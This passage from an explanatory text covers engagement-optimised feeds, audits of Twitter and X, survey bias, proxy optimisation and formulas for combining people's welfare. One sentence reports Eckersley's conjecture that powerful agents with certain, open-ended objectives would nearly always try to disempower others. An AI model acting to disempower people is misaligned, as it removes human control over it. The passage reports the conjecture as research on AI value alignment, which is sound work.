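Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of someone like Ana. They assume the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading users' behaviour rather than from the pursuit of profit.

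The user has an impulsive side, which they call system 1, and a reflective side, system 2. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, taking into account what the impulsive side is likely to do. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it still wants more.
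- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead, for each item watched.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item draws the impulsive side on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session then has two phases.

1. While the reflective side wants more, the chance of its having had enough after each item is 1 − q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item brings a net gain of v − W, for a total of (v − W)/(1 − q).
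2. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when the impulsive side lets go. This takes p/(1 − p) further items on average. They bring no value and each costs W, for a total of −pW/(1 − p).

Adding the phases gives the expected session length T and the expected welfare S:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

When only p rises, every extra item lengthens the session by one and reduces welfare by W. If S would be negative, the reflective side keeps the user away and both quantities are zero. The table uses q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1.

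| Moreishness p | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

A platform that maximised session length would set p at five-sixths, where users gain nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length always leaves users with no gain when only p varies. If p rose slightly further, people would quit altogether, which would explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

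The operator can't tell from session length alone which kind of change it has made. If p stays at zero and q rises to 0.9 because the content holds the user's considered interest for longer, sessions also last ten items, but welfare is 10 instead of 0.

Longer use can mean lower welfare even when the user has no impulsive side. With p = 0, q = 0.9 and v = 1.2, the user watches ten items and gains only 2. A long series of instructional videos might be an example if one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the engagement-maximising content differs from the welfare-maximising content, it is either more moreish, or longer-lasting and less valuable per item.

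Some moreishness can increase welfare. If making items more tempting also makes them better, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, welfare rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. Engagement is a reasonable proxy for welfare when no content is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value.

The model takes as given the judgement that only the reflective side's interests count as welfare. It also assumes that users can estimate how much they will gain from a visit. Someone who repeatedly underestimates the pull of an app would keep returning even though the visits left them worse off, so users could be worse off than the table suggests. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out one feature of addiction, which is that past use changes how much people enjoy later use.

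### What it costs users to correct the system

When a system misreads its users, they can try to steer it by refusing what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead users must plan for this to be worthwhile.

In one example, someone wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Her reflective side decides whether to start listening, and her impulsive side decides how long to continue. She listens to the singer's songs for longer, so a system that maximises engagement has reason to suggest them. To get the system to stop, she must turn down songs she would have quite enjoyed.

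Let b be the reward from calm music and a the smaller reward from the singer. When people with different tastes dominate the system's default, Shirali finds that refusing pays only if the listener looks ahead by more than

b/(b − a)

recommendations. With rewards of 10 and 8, she must look more than five recommendations ahead. With rewards of 10 and 9.5, the figure is twenty. The closer the temptation comes to what she really wants, the more patience she needs to get rid of it. A listener with less patience accepts every song by the singer, and her record of acceptances looks just like a devoted fan's.

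A signal that takes a little effort shortens the required horizon. Suppose the app adds a button for showing disinterest, pressing it takes the listener 1 unit of effort, and the singer's songs hold her for twice as long as calm music. In the case with rewards of 10 and 8, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5, because she can tell the system what she wants without giving up so many songs. Shirali's result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that users know their own rewards and that the system correctly works out their strategies. Even so, it points to the effort of people who have to train the feed themselves, which engagement figures omit.

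### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so nobody saw them in advance. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

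The table gives the average difference between the two feeds. The unit is the standard deviation of each rating in the chronological feed, so 0.47 is nearly half the typical spread.

| Outcome | Engagement feed relative to chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
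| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, so the ranking didn't simply fail by users' own standards. It did worst on politics, where it selected the most anger and participants liked its tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

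Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want to see more. The ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty formed the feed, which contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

Most of this improvement came from showing users fewer tweets from their political opponents. The new feed contained less hostility towards users' own group, but about as much towards their opponents. Users' views of the two groups were no better than with the engagement feed. Ranking by stated preference could therefore create an echo chamber, in which people see mainly what they already agree with.

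The small pool of tweets limits this finding. About half of them came from the engagement ranking, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents for the new feed to promote. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards an out-group, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the audit covered each feed at a single moment. The chronological feed isn't a perfectly neutral comparison either, since the engagement ranking influences whom people follow.

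The result also raises the question of which preferences should count. If Ana sincerely wants to see her opponents humiliated, a stated-preference score counts that the same way it counts a wish for gardening videos. The economist John Harsanyi argued for excluding antisocial preferences, such as malice and envy, from social welfare. An operator who follows him has to decide which preferences are antisocial, and on a political feed, users on both sides would dispute the decision.

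### X's feed and its users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later Stanford-led study, compared X's For You feed with the values of 715 Americans who used X in September and October 2024. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the team set quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and used a browser extension to collect each person's For You feed and the feed of accounts they followed.

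Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed participants on 19 of Schwartz's values and scored posts on the same scale. Posts from accounts that participants followed tended to match their values, while X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a first-person account of the research, describes the method differently, as a comparison with the values in users' own posts.

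Users mostly liked posts they agreed with but often replied to posts they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. Suppose the rest were all likes. With the weights X published in 2023, every 1,000 interactions would then include 68 replies worth 918 points and 932 likes worth 466, so replies would supply about two-thirds of the total. The 2024 system may have used other weights, so this is only a rough illustration of how a rare action can dominate a score.

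The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Fast Company Middle East attributes this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. Epstein was more cautious, telling 404 Media that X might simply carry more right-wing content. An observational study can't easily separate these explanations. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since acknowledged that angry replies led people to see more provocative posts. He said X fixed this in July 2026 by giving much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. He also said provocative posts fell by an order of magnitude, but that figure is the company's own.

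The study is good evidence that engagement and declared values can diverge, but weaker evidence about how a feed should rank posts, because a survey of values doesn't measure what people want to read. Epstein told 404 Media that many people may value diverse content, which is not one of the 19 values, and that value-based feeds could produce their own echo chambers.

### Surveys and who answers them

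Operators can survey people about whether they were satisfied, but surveys yield far less data than logs. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to check when engagement is a good guide to welfare, for example by seeing whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. An operator could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the model, people consume p/(1 − p) more items than they wanted to, so the operator could work out p from this excess. Minimising the excess would be a poor objective, because it is zero for people who never visit.

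The people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Suppose 800 of an app's 1,000 users are content and 200 are unhappy. If 2% of the contented users answer and 8% of the unhappy ones do, the operator receives 16 replies from each group. It concludes that half its users are unhappy, when the true share is a fifth. In general,

bias = covariance of response rate and answer / average response rate

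If both groups responded at the same rate, the covariance would be zero and so would the bias. Here the bias is 0.0096/0.032, or 0.3, which is the gap between 50% and 20%. Sending the survey to more people doesn't change this bias. Weighting the answers helps if response rates depend on something the operator knows, such as age, but not if they depend on unhappiness itself. Following up a random sample of people who didn't answer would be more reliable.

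Differences in feedback rates can also distort a feed. If viewers press an approval button after 5% of the comedy clips they enjoy and 1% of the documentaries they enjoy, a count of approvals favours comedy five to one even when people enjoy both equally. Shirali mentions that such differences can lead a system to favour some content without anyone intending it.

Users' answers are also sparse. Four hundred replies may be enough to compare two versions of a feed, but most individual posts will receive none, so operators train models to predict the answers users would have given. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow explains that YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trains a model on their ratings to predict everyone else's.

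A model can pull estimates based on few answers towards the overall average. Suppose it treats the average rating of 3 as if it came from 20 earlier answers. A specialist subject with four ratings of 5 gets an estimate of (4 × 5 + 20 × 3)/24, or 3.33. A popular subject with 400 ratings averaging 4 gets 3.95 and ranks higher, although viewers of the specialist subject were happier. Without this adjustment, the top of the ranking would fill up with posts that happened to get a few generous ratings. An operator might survey small groups more often, which would reduce both errors.

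### Inferring value from several kinds of behaviour

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) applies measurement theory to this problem. Social scientists use measurement theory for things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or the quality of a democracy. They define the thing, specify how it relates to what they can observe, then test whether the resulting measure behaves as it should. The paper treats a tweet's value to a user as a hidden quantity, and clicks, likes and replies as imperfect evidence of it.

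The method needs an anchor, which is a behaviour with a known relationship to value. On Twitter, the researchers' anchor was the option to see a kind of tweet less often, since hardly anyone would choose it for a tweet they valued. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose users never choose this option for tweets they value and choose it for 10% of tweets they don't. If they choose it for 1% of the tweets they like and 4% of those they reply to, then they didn't value about 10% of the tweets they liked and 40% of those they replied to. A reply would then be much weaker evidence of value than a like.

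Milli and colleagues describe the method as using passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with and predicts what users say they want. The calculation above also assumes that people who dislike a tweet are equally likely to use the option whether they clicked "Like" or replied. If those who replied are more likely to use it, the 40% is too high. The approach can't remove such assumptions, but it makes them explicit so that others can check them.

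### Retention and quality labels

Long-term retention, meaning whether users come back over weeks or months, has one clear advantage over session length. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective side decides whether to visit, so a return is a considered choice. But retention shows only whether the visit was worth making, so it doesn't distinguish the users with welfare of 5 and 0 in the earlier table, who both return. Retention also depends on the alternatives. If a rival app closes or all of Ana's friends are on one platform, she may keep coming back even though the platform has not improved. Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement feed to make readers feel happier and less angry, partly because platforms test their rankings for retention. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

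Quality labels describe the content rather than the user's reaction to it. A platform can ask experts to grade news sources, or have a language model classify posts. Labels can cover every item, including those nobody has watched, and they don't reward a post for provoking people. In the Twitter audit, labels from GPT-4 gave broadly the same results as readers' judgements. However, a label doesn't show whether an accurate article was useful to Ana. A single quality grade also combines things that people may want in different proportions, such as accuracy and balance.

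### Optimising a partial measure

Any practical measure of welfare leaves something out, and the omission matters more as the system gets better at maximising the rest. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of it for systems whose objective covers only some of the things their designers care about.

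In their example, a feed's designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four. They draw on a limited supply of attention and screen space, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard, so the designer's proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table follows one possible path, with starting values chosen for illustration.

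| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | Proxy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy works well, because revenue and engagement quality are so low that raising them takes little away from the other two. At this stage, a unit of the budget brings seven times as much benefit when it goes to revenue as when it goes to diversity. By the middle stage the benefits are equal, and after that further gains in the proxy reduce welfare. As the proxy rises by its last 0.14 points, welfare falls by nearly 2 points. An analyst who compared the two columns only between the start and the middle would have concluded that the proxy was excellent.

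If optimisation settles at a final state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that everything missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. They also show when the resulting loss can be as large as one likes:

- The things people care about compete for limited resources.
- Pushing any one of them far enough becomes either impossible or not worth what it displaces. This is usually the case when benefits diminish or costs rise.
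- Something missing from the proxy can fall low enough to outweigh the gains. In the table nothing falls below zero, so the final loss is modest.
- The system goes on maximising the same proxy towards its limit.

A weak optimiser, or one switched off at the middle stage, can therefore do a lot of good with a partial measure. The result also applies to welfare measures, so a feed that maximised predicted survey satisfaction would still sacrifice anything the survey didn't cover.

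Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The designer can require the system to leave everything outside the proxy unchanged, which prevents the damage but is hard to enforce because the list of those things is long and partly unknown. The designer can also revise the proxy regularly, so that it always contains whatever currently gives the most benefit per unit of resources. This is certain to help only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of revisions. In their model, combining the two methods reaches the best possible state.

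Revising the proxy regularly requires some knowledge of what it omits, but rough, infrequent measurements may be enough. A quarterly survey of community well-being would be too slow to rank posts, but it could show that well-being had fallen from 7 to 5 and that the proxy needed changing. The survey would have to go to households in the community, because an in-app survey would miss everyone who doesn't use the app.

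## Choosing the formula that combines people's welfare

Once an operator has a number for each person's welfare, it needs a formula that turns those numbers into a single score. Suppose it can choose among three policies, which would leave three people with these levels of welfare:

| Policy | First person | Second person | Third person | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 1 | 21 | 96 | 1 |
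| B | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 189 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 100 | 4 |

All three policies are Pareto efficient, since switching from any one to another makes somebody worse off. Policy A has the highest sum of welfare, B the highest product and C the highest minimum, so the policy the system chooses depends on the formula.

### The sum, maximin and the Nash product

Write uᵢ for the welfare of person i and wᵢ for that person's welfare weight. The weighted sum is

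w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

In an equally weighted sum, an extra unit of welfare counts the same however well off the recipient already is, so a policy that gives everyone a welfare level of 7 would tie with policy A.

Maximin scores each policy by its lowest value, min(u₁, …, uₙ). It comes from Rawls's difference principle. According to *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022), this principle allows inequality only to the extent needed to improve the lot of the worst-off. The formula ignores gains to anyone else, so (5, 5, 4) ties with (500, 500, 4). A refinement called leximax breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest values, then the third-lowest, and so on.

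The Nash product, u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. Raising anyone's welfare by 10% raises the product by 10%, so one unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. The product works only if every value is positive. One person at zero makes the score zero, and two negative values multiply to a positive one, so (−2, −3, 5) would score 30.

### The isoelastic family

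The isoelastic family includes all three formulas, with equal weights, as special cases:

W = (u₁^(1−γ) + … + uₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

For γ = 1, where the general formula would divide by zero, W = ln u₁ + … + ln uₙ. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) uses this family of formulas for problems such as allocating hospital beds, donor organs and airport landing slots, where it is hard to compensate the losers with money.

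The parameter γ measures inequality aversion, which is how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone who is worse off. A small gain to a person at level u adds u^(−γ) per unit to social welfare. Under policy A, a small gain to the third person, at level 1, therefore counts 12^γ times as much as the same gain to the first person, at level 12. The ratio is 1 when γ is 0, 12 when γ is 1, and 144 when γ is 2.

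The special cases follow from the formula:

- At γ = 0 every exponent is 1, which leaves the plain sum.
- At γ = 1 the score is the sum of the logarithms. This equals the logarithm of the product, so it ranks policies exactly as the product does.
- At very large γ the lowest value dominates. Under policy B with γ = 10, the third person's term is about 2,000 times as large as the second person's, and the ranking approaches maximin.

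For γ = 2 the score is minus the sum of 1/uᵢ. Policy A scores −(1/12 + 1/8 + 1), or −1.208, B scores −0.587 and C scores −0.650, so B is best. Scores for different values of γ are in different units, so it helps to convert each one into the equal level of welfare that would be just as good. With p = 1 − γ, that level is

((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The generalised p-mean ranks policies in the same order as W. At γ = 1, it is the nth root of the product of the n people's welfare levels.

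| γ | A (12, 8, 1) | B (9, 7, 3) | C (5, 5, 4) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 7.00 | 6.33 | 4.67 | A |
| 0.4 | 6.15 | 6.11 | 4.66 | A |
| 0.5 | 5.91 | 6.05 | 4.65 | B |
| 1 (product) | 4.58 | 5.74 | 4.64 | B |
| 2 | 2.48 | 5.11 | 4.62 | B |
| 3 | 1.71 | 4.57 | 4.59 | C |
| 10 | 1.13 | 3.39 | 4.40 | C |
| Very large (maximin) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | C |

As γ rises, the chosen policy changes from A to B at about 0.42 and from B to C at about 2.95. Policy C's figures hardly change because its three values are nearly equal, while A's fall quickly because of the third person.

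### Formulas based on rank or a threshold

The generalised Gini function gives each person a weight that depends on their place in the ranking. Sort the values from lowest to highest and call them u₍₁₎, u₍₂₎, …, u₍ₙ₎. The score is

w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0

Equal weights give the plain sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest value gives maximin. The Nash product isn't a member of this family. With weights of 5, 3 and 1 on the lowest, middle and highest values, A scores 41, B scores 45 and C scores 40. Dividing each score by 9, the sum of the weights, gives average welfare multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

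The AI Economist's score, equality times productivity, is also a rank-weighted sum of incomes, because its designers measured equality with a rescaled Gini coefficient. For three people, the weights are 2, 1 and 0, from the lowest earner to the highest. An extra dollar for the top earner therefore adds nothing to the score, though this is hard to see from the designers' formula.

With a rank-based score, the choice between two policies can depend on the welfare of someone whom neither policy affects. Suppose one policy gives two people welfare of 4 and 9, the other gives them 5 and 7, and a third person has the same welfare either way. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, from worst-off to best-off, the first policy scores higher by 57 to 56 if the third person is at 10, but the second scores higher by 27 to 26 if the third person is at 1. This can't happen in the isoelastic family, where an unaffected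 person adds the same amount to both scores. Some people will welcome the sensitivity because it reflects the shape of the whole distribution. For an operator with millions of users, it means that a decision affecting only a few of them depends on the welfare of all of them.

Chen and Hooker describe a third approach, which they think may be easier to interpret than γ. The designer picks a gap Δ, and people whose welfare is within Δ of the lowest get special priority:

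W = (n − 1)Δ + the sum over everyone of max(uᵢ − Δ, lowest u)

At Δ = 0 this is the sum, and at very large Δ it is maximin. Of the three policies, A is best for any Δ below 4.5, C is best for any Δ above it, and B is never best. Two families that both run from the sum to maximin can therefore differ in whether they ever rank a compromise first. Chen and Hooker also point out a weakness. The people who get priority, apart from the very worst-off, can gain or lose without affecting the score, as long as their welfare stays within Δ of the lowest.

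### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

The calculations so far assume that one unit represents the same amount of welfare for all three people. Suppose the third person had answered the operator's survey on a scale with ten times as many points. The scores for policies A, B and C become (12, 8, 10), (9, 7, 30) and (5, 5, 40), although nobody's life has changed. The sums are now 30, 46 and 50, so C has the highest. The lowest values are 8, 7 and 5, so A is best by maximin. Each product is ten times what it was, so B still has the highest.

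The table shows the effects of other changes of scale as well:

| Change of scale | Best by sum | Best by product | Best by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Multiply the third person's values by 10 | C | B | A |
| Add 10 to the third person's values | A | A | A |
| Take the square root of everyone's values | B | B | C |

A formula is safe to use when the changes that would upset it can't arise from the way the operator measured welfare. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, turn this into a procedure for engineers, who first decide which comparisons between people they can defend and then use a formula that needs no others. The requirements are these:

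- The sum needs a common unit, so that a gain of 2 for one person is comparable with a loss of 3 for another. It doesn't need a common zero, since adding 10 to one person's values adds 10 to every policy's total.
- Maximin needs comparable levels, so that it makes sense to ask who is worst off. It doesn't need to know by how much.
- The product needs a fixed zero for each person, but no common unit.
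- The rest of the isoelastic family needs both a common unit and a meaningful common zero.
- The generalised Gini function, apart from its special cases, needs a common unit and comparable levels, but the zero can be anywhere on the scale.

Shilov and colleagues also show that the ways in which welfare can be compared across people nearly determine the formula, provided the ranking respects unanimous preferences and orders any two options only by the welfare those two produce. If only units of welfare are comparable, the operator must use a weighted sum, with equal weights if it also wants to treat people interchangeably. If only levels of welfare are comparable, it must use maximin, given a further mild equity condition.

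Irrigation is one of the cases Shilov and colleagues consider. Farms differ in soil and crops, so nobody can say whether an extra litre does more for one farmer than for another. Each farmer holds water rights cᵢ, which become the exponents in the product of the farmers' benefits. If benefit is proportional to water, the best allocation gives each farmer the share cᵢ/(c₁ + … + cₙ), however productive the farm is. Farmers with rights of 3, 2 and 1 would get 30, 20 and 10 units out of 60. Maximizing the plain sum of benefits would give all 60 to the most productive farm.

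The same property affects lending. Chen and Hooker model a bank that divides a fixed fund among applicants, where each applicant's expected benefit is the predicted chance of repayment times the size of the loan. If the bank maximises the sum of these benefits, it lends first to the applicants most likely to repay. If it maximises the product, the repayment chances multiply every possible score by the same constant, so they don't affect the allocation. The bank then gives everyone the same amount, up to what each person asked for. Using a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, 200 of whom served as applicants in each test, Chen and Hooker found that the sum favoured applicants aged 35 and over, while the product shared the money more evenly between age groups but was somewhat less efficient. A bank may not want to ignore repayment to that extent. The model also counts a default as zero benefit,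 though a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than with no loan.

The product's weak point is that it depends on where each person's zero is set. In the irrigation case, the zero is having no water. For road traffic, Shilov and colleagues suggest measuring each person's gain from the delays they would face without any controls. That choice preserves whatever advantages the existing traffic pattern gives. Shifting one person's zero can change which policy is best, as the third row of the table shows.

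Economists have tried to avoid these comparisons. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) describes how many of them turned to Pareto efficiency in the 1930s. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks then proposed approving a change if the winners could in principle compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Analysts apply this test by adding up willingness to pay, which still compares people, as the heater case showed. Manski cites a review of criminal-justice policy that concedes that such an analysis would recommend moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one.

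### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a weighted sum is the only option. His theorem concerns choices under risk, where each option is a lottery that assigns probabilities to outcomes. It has these premises:

1. Each person ranks all lotteries over the outcomes in a complete and transitive order. The order is continuous, so tiny changes in probabilities don't reverse a strict preference. It also satisfies independence, so mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better. These are the axioms of expected utility, and they imply that the person acts as if maximising the expected value of some function uᵢ.
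2. The social ranking satisfies the same axioms, so it maximises the expected value of some function U.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

The conclusion is that there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

U = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b

If society must also prefer any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the constants a₁ to aₙ can all be positive.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a utility of 9 with the heater and 1 without it. A coin toss for the heater gives each an expected utility of 5, so both prefer it to a guaranteed utility of 4 each. If the city scores each final outcome by the square root of the product of their utilities, either result of the toss scores √(9 × 1), or 3, while the guarantee scores √(4 × 4), or 4. The city would choose the guarantee, although both people prefer the toss.

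The city could instead apply the formula to expected utilities. The toss then scores 5 and beats the guarantee, but this breaks the second premise. Giving the heater outright to either Ana or Ben scores 3, so under independence a toss between them should be no better. The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this in 1967 to argue that society should reject independence, because a coin toss is fairer than picking someone.

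Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that both methods are used in reinforcement learning. Scoring each outcome suits one-off decisions, while scoring expected totals suits repeated decisions whose rewards accumulate. A feed makes thousands of choices per user, so good and bad luck may largely even out, which favours scoring expected totals.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which weights a designer should use. Each uᵢ has an arbitrary unit, so the designer can multiply one person's function by 10, divide that person's weight by 10 and keep the same ranking. Amartya Sen and John Weymark have also objected that uᵢ describes a person's choices under risk, and the theorem doesn't show that it measures how well the person's life is going. If people are cautious and their utility is the square root of their welfare, the sum of utilities gives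 the same ranking as the isoelastic formula with γ = 0.5 applied to welfare, and policy B ranks above policy A. A designer can therefore accept every premise of the theorem and still be averse to inequality in welfare.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which he first published in 1950, is about rules that turn people's rankings into a social ranking. For a finite group of at least two people and at least three options, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

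- It accepts every possible combination of complete and transitive individual rankings, and always produces a complete and transitive social ranking.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, society does too.
- The social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y, and on no other option. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which differs from Harsanyi's independence.
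- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes society's, whatever the others want.

Majority voting between pairs fails the first condition, as the circle among news, friends' posts and comedy showed. A rule that awards points for each place in a ranking fails the third condition, because moving one option up or down can change the gap in points between two others.

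The theorem constrains a designer who has only rankings, such as a set of judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better. It doesn't rule out the sum, the product or maximin, because these use more information than rankings contain. In the example, the first two people rank the policies A, B, C and the third ranks them C, B, A. The rankings don't show that a move from A to B would lower the first person's welfare by 3 and the second's by 1 while raising the third's by 2.

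Arrow's theorem still applies when the operator collects numerical welfare scores instead of rankings, if each person's score has its own unit and its own zero. Arrow's conditions then leave only dictatorship, so the operator needs some way of comparing welfare between people. For some groups, though, rankings alone are enough. If users differ only in how much politics they want, and each likes a feed less the further it is from their ideal amount, majority voting yields a consistent ranking when the number of voters is odd.

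### Impossibility results and uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks that Arrow's conditions may not apply to AI systems, which might be able to compare people's welfare. He is more concerned about theorems in population ethics, the study of outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved many of them. One can be illustrated with a group of 100 people at a very high welfare of 90, and with levels of 2 or below standing for lives barely worth living:

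1. The 100 people at 90 are at least as good as any population at level 2 or below, however large.
2. Raising the 100 to 91 and adding a crowd of people at level 1 doesn't make things worse, since everyone gains or has a life worth living.
3. If the crowd is large enough, putting everyone at an equal 1.5 is at least as good.
4. Putting the same number of people at 2 is better still.

Many people find each step plausible, but together they imply that the population at level 2 is better than the original 100, which contradicts the first step. No complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four. The plain sum satisfies the last three and violates the first. With 17,900 newcomers, the total is 27,000 in both steps 2 and 3, and 36,000 at level 2, four times the original 9,000.

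Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. Training a system on human judgements doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking. One of the two alternatives he suggests is an objective that leaves some pairs unranked. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in the circle must then be left undecided, because if only one were, the others would determine it.

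The other alternative gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one step of a circle with n steps, so the probabilities of breaking each step add up to at least 1. At least one of them is therefore 1/n or more, which is 25% in the example. The system could act when one option is likely enough to be best, and otherwise ask a person to decide. Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with open-ended objectives that contain no uncertainty will nearly always try to disempower others.

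One reply is that most feeds and allocation systems don't affect who exists. For a fixed group of people, the isoelastic formulas give complete rankings without any such circle. Eckersley answers that similar conflicts already arise in official decisions, and a system that allocates medical resources can affect fertility and length of life. His theorem matters in those cases, but it gives an operator little reason to avoid a complete ranking of news feeds.

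Others would reject one of the steps. The philosopher Michael Huemer accepts that a large enough population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a view into a system while people disagree about it. But an undecided system still has to do something, and if it waits for a human decision about the heater, Ben stays cold in the meantime. Treating unranked options as interchangeable is also risky. If x is better than z, but neither can be ranked against y, a system could switch from x to y and later from y to z, ending up with a definitely worse option. Uncertainty is therefore most useful when the system has a competent person to ask and enough time to wait for the answer.

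### The price of fairness

An operator that settles on a formula other than the sum may want to know how much total welfare it gives up. Bertsimas and colleagues study this loss as a share of the largest possible total, which is known as the price of fairness:

price of fairness = (largest total − total under the chosen policy) / largest total

In the example, the largest total is 21. Choosing B by the product lowers the total by (21 − 19)/21, or 9.5%. Choosing C by maximin lowers it by 7/21, or 33%.

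The loss to the worst-off person matters too. The highest achievable minimum is 4. Choosing A by the sum leaves the worst-off person with 1, which is 75% less, while B leaves them with 3, or 25% less. Compared with A, policy B triples the welfare of the worst-off person and lowers the total by about a tenth. Moving from B to C raises the third person's welfare by a third but lowers the total by almost another quarter.

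Bertsimas and colleagues calculate the worst-case size of these losses. As the number of people n grows, the guaranteed share of the largest possible total welfare shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ/(γ+1)). At γ = 1 this is 1/√n, so with a hundred times as many people, the guaranteed share is a tenth as large. The guaranteed share of the highest possible minimum welfare shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/γ), so a larger γ protects the worst-off person better. Actual losses can be far smaller than in these worst cases.

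The price of fairness, like the sum, depends on measuring everyone's welfare in a common unit, so an operator who doubts that its units are comparable should also doubt the price. If the third person's scale is multiplied by 10, policy C has the largest total, 50. Maximin now leads to policy A, at a price of 40% of that total.

The name also wrongly suggests that the sum is a neutral starting point. Willingness to pay was not neutral for the heater either. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of American airports in bad weather, when the regulator has to reassign landing slots. Minimising the total cost of delays would be a natural objective, but in practice the emphasis was on treating the airlines fairly. An operator who starts from fairness could just as well speak of the "price of efficiency".

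### Choosing a policy without settling γ

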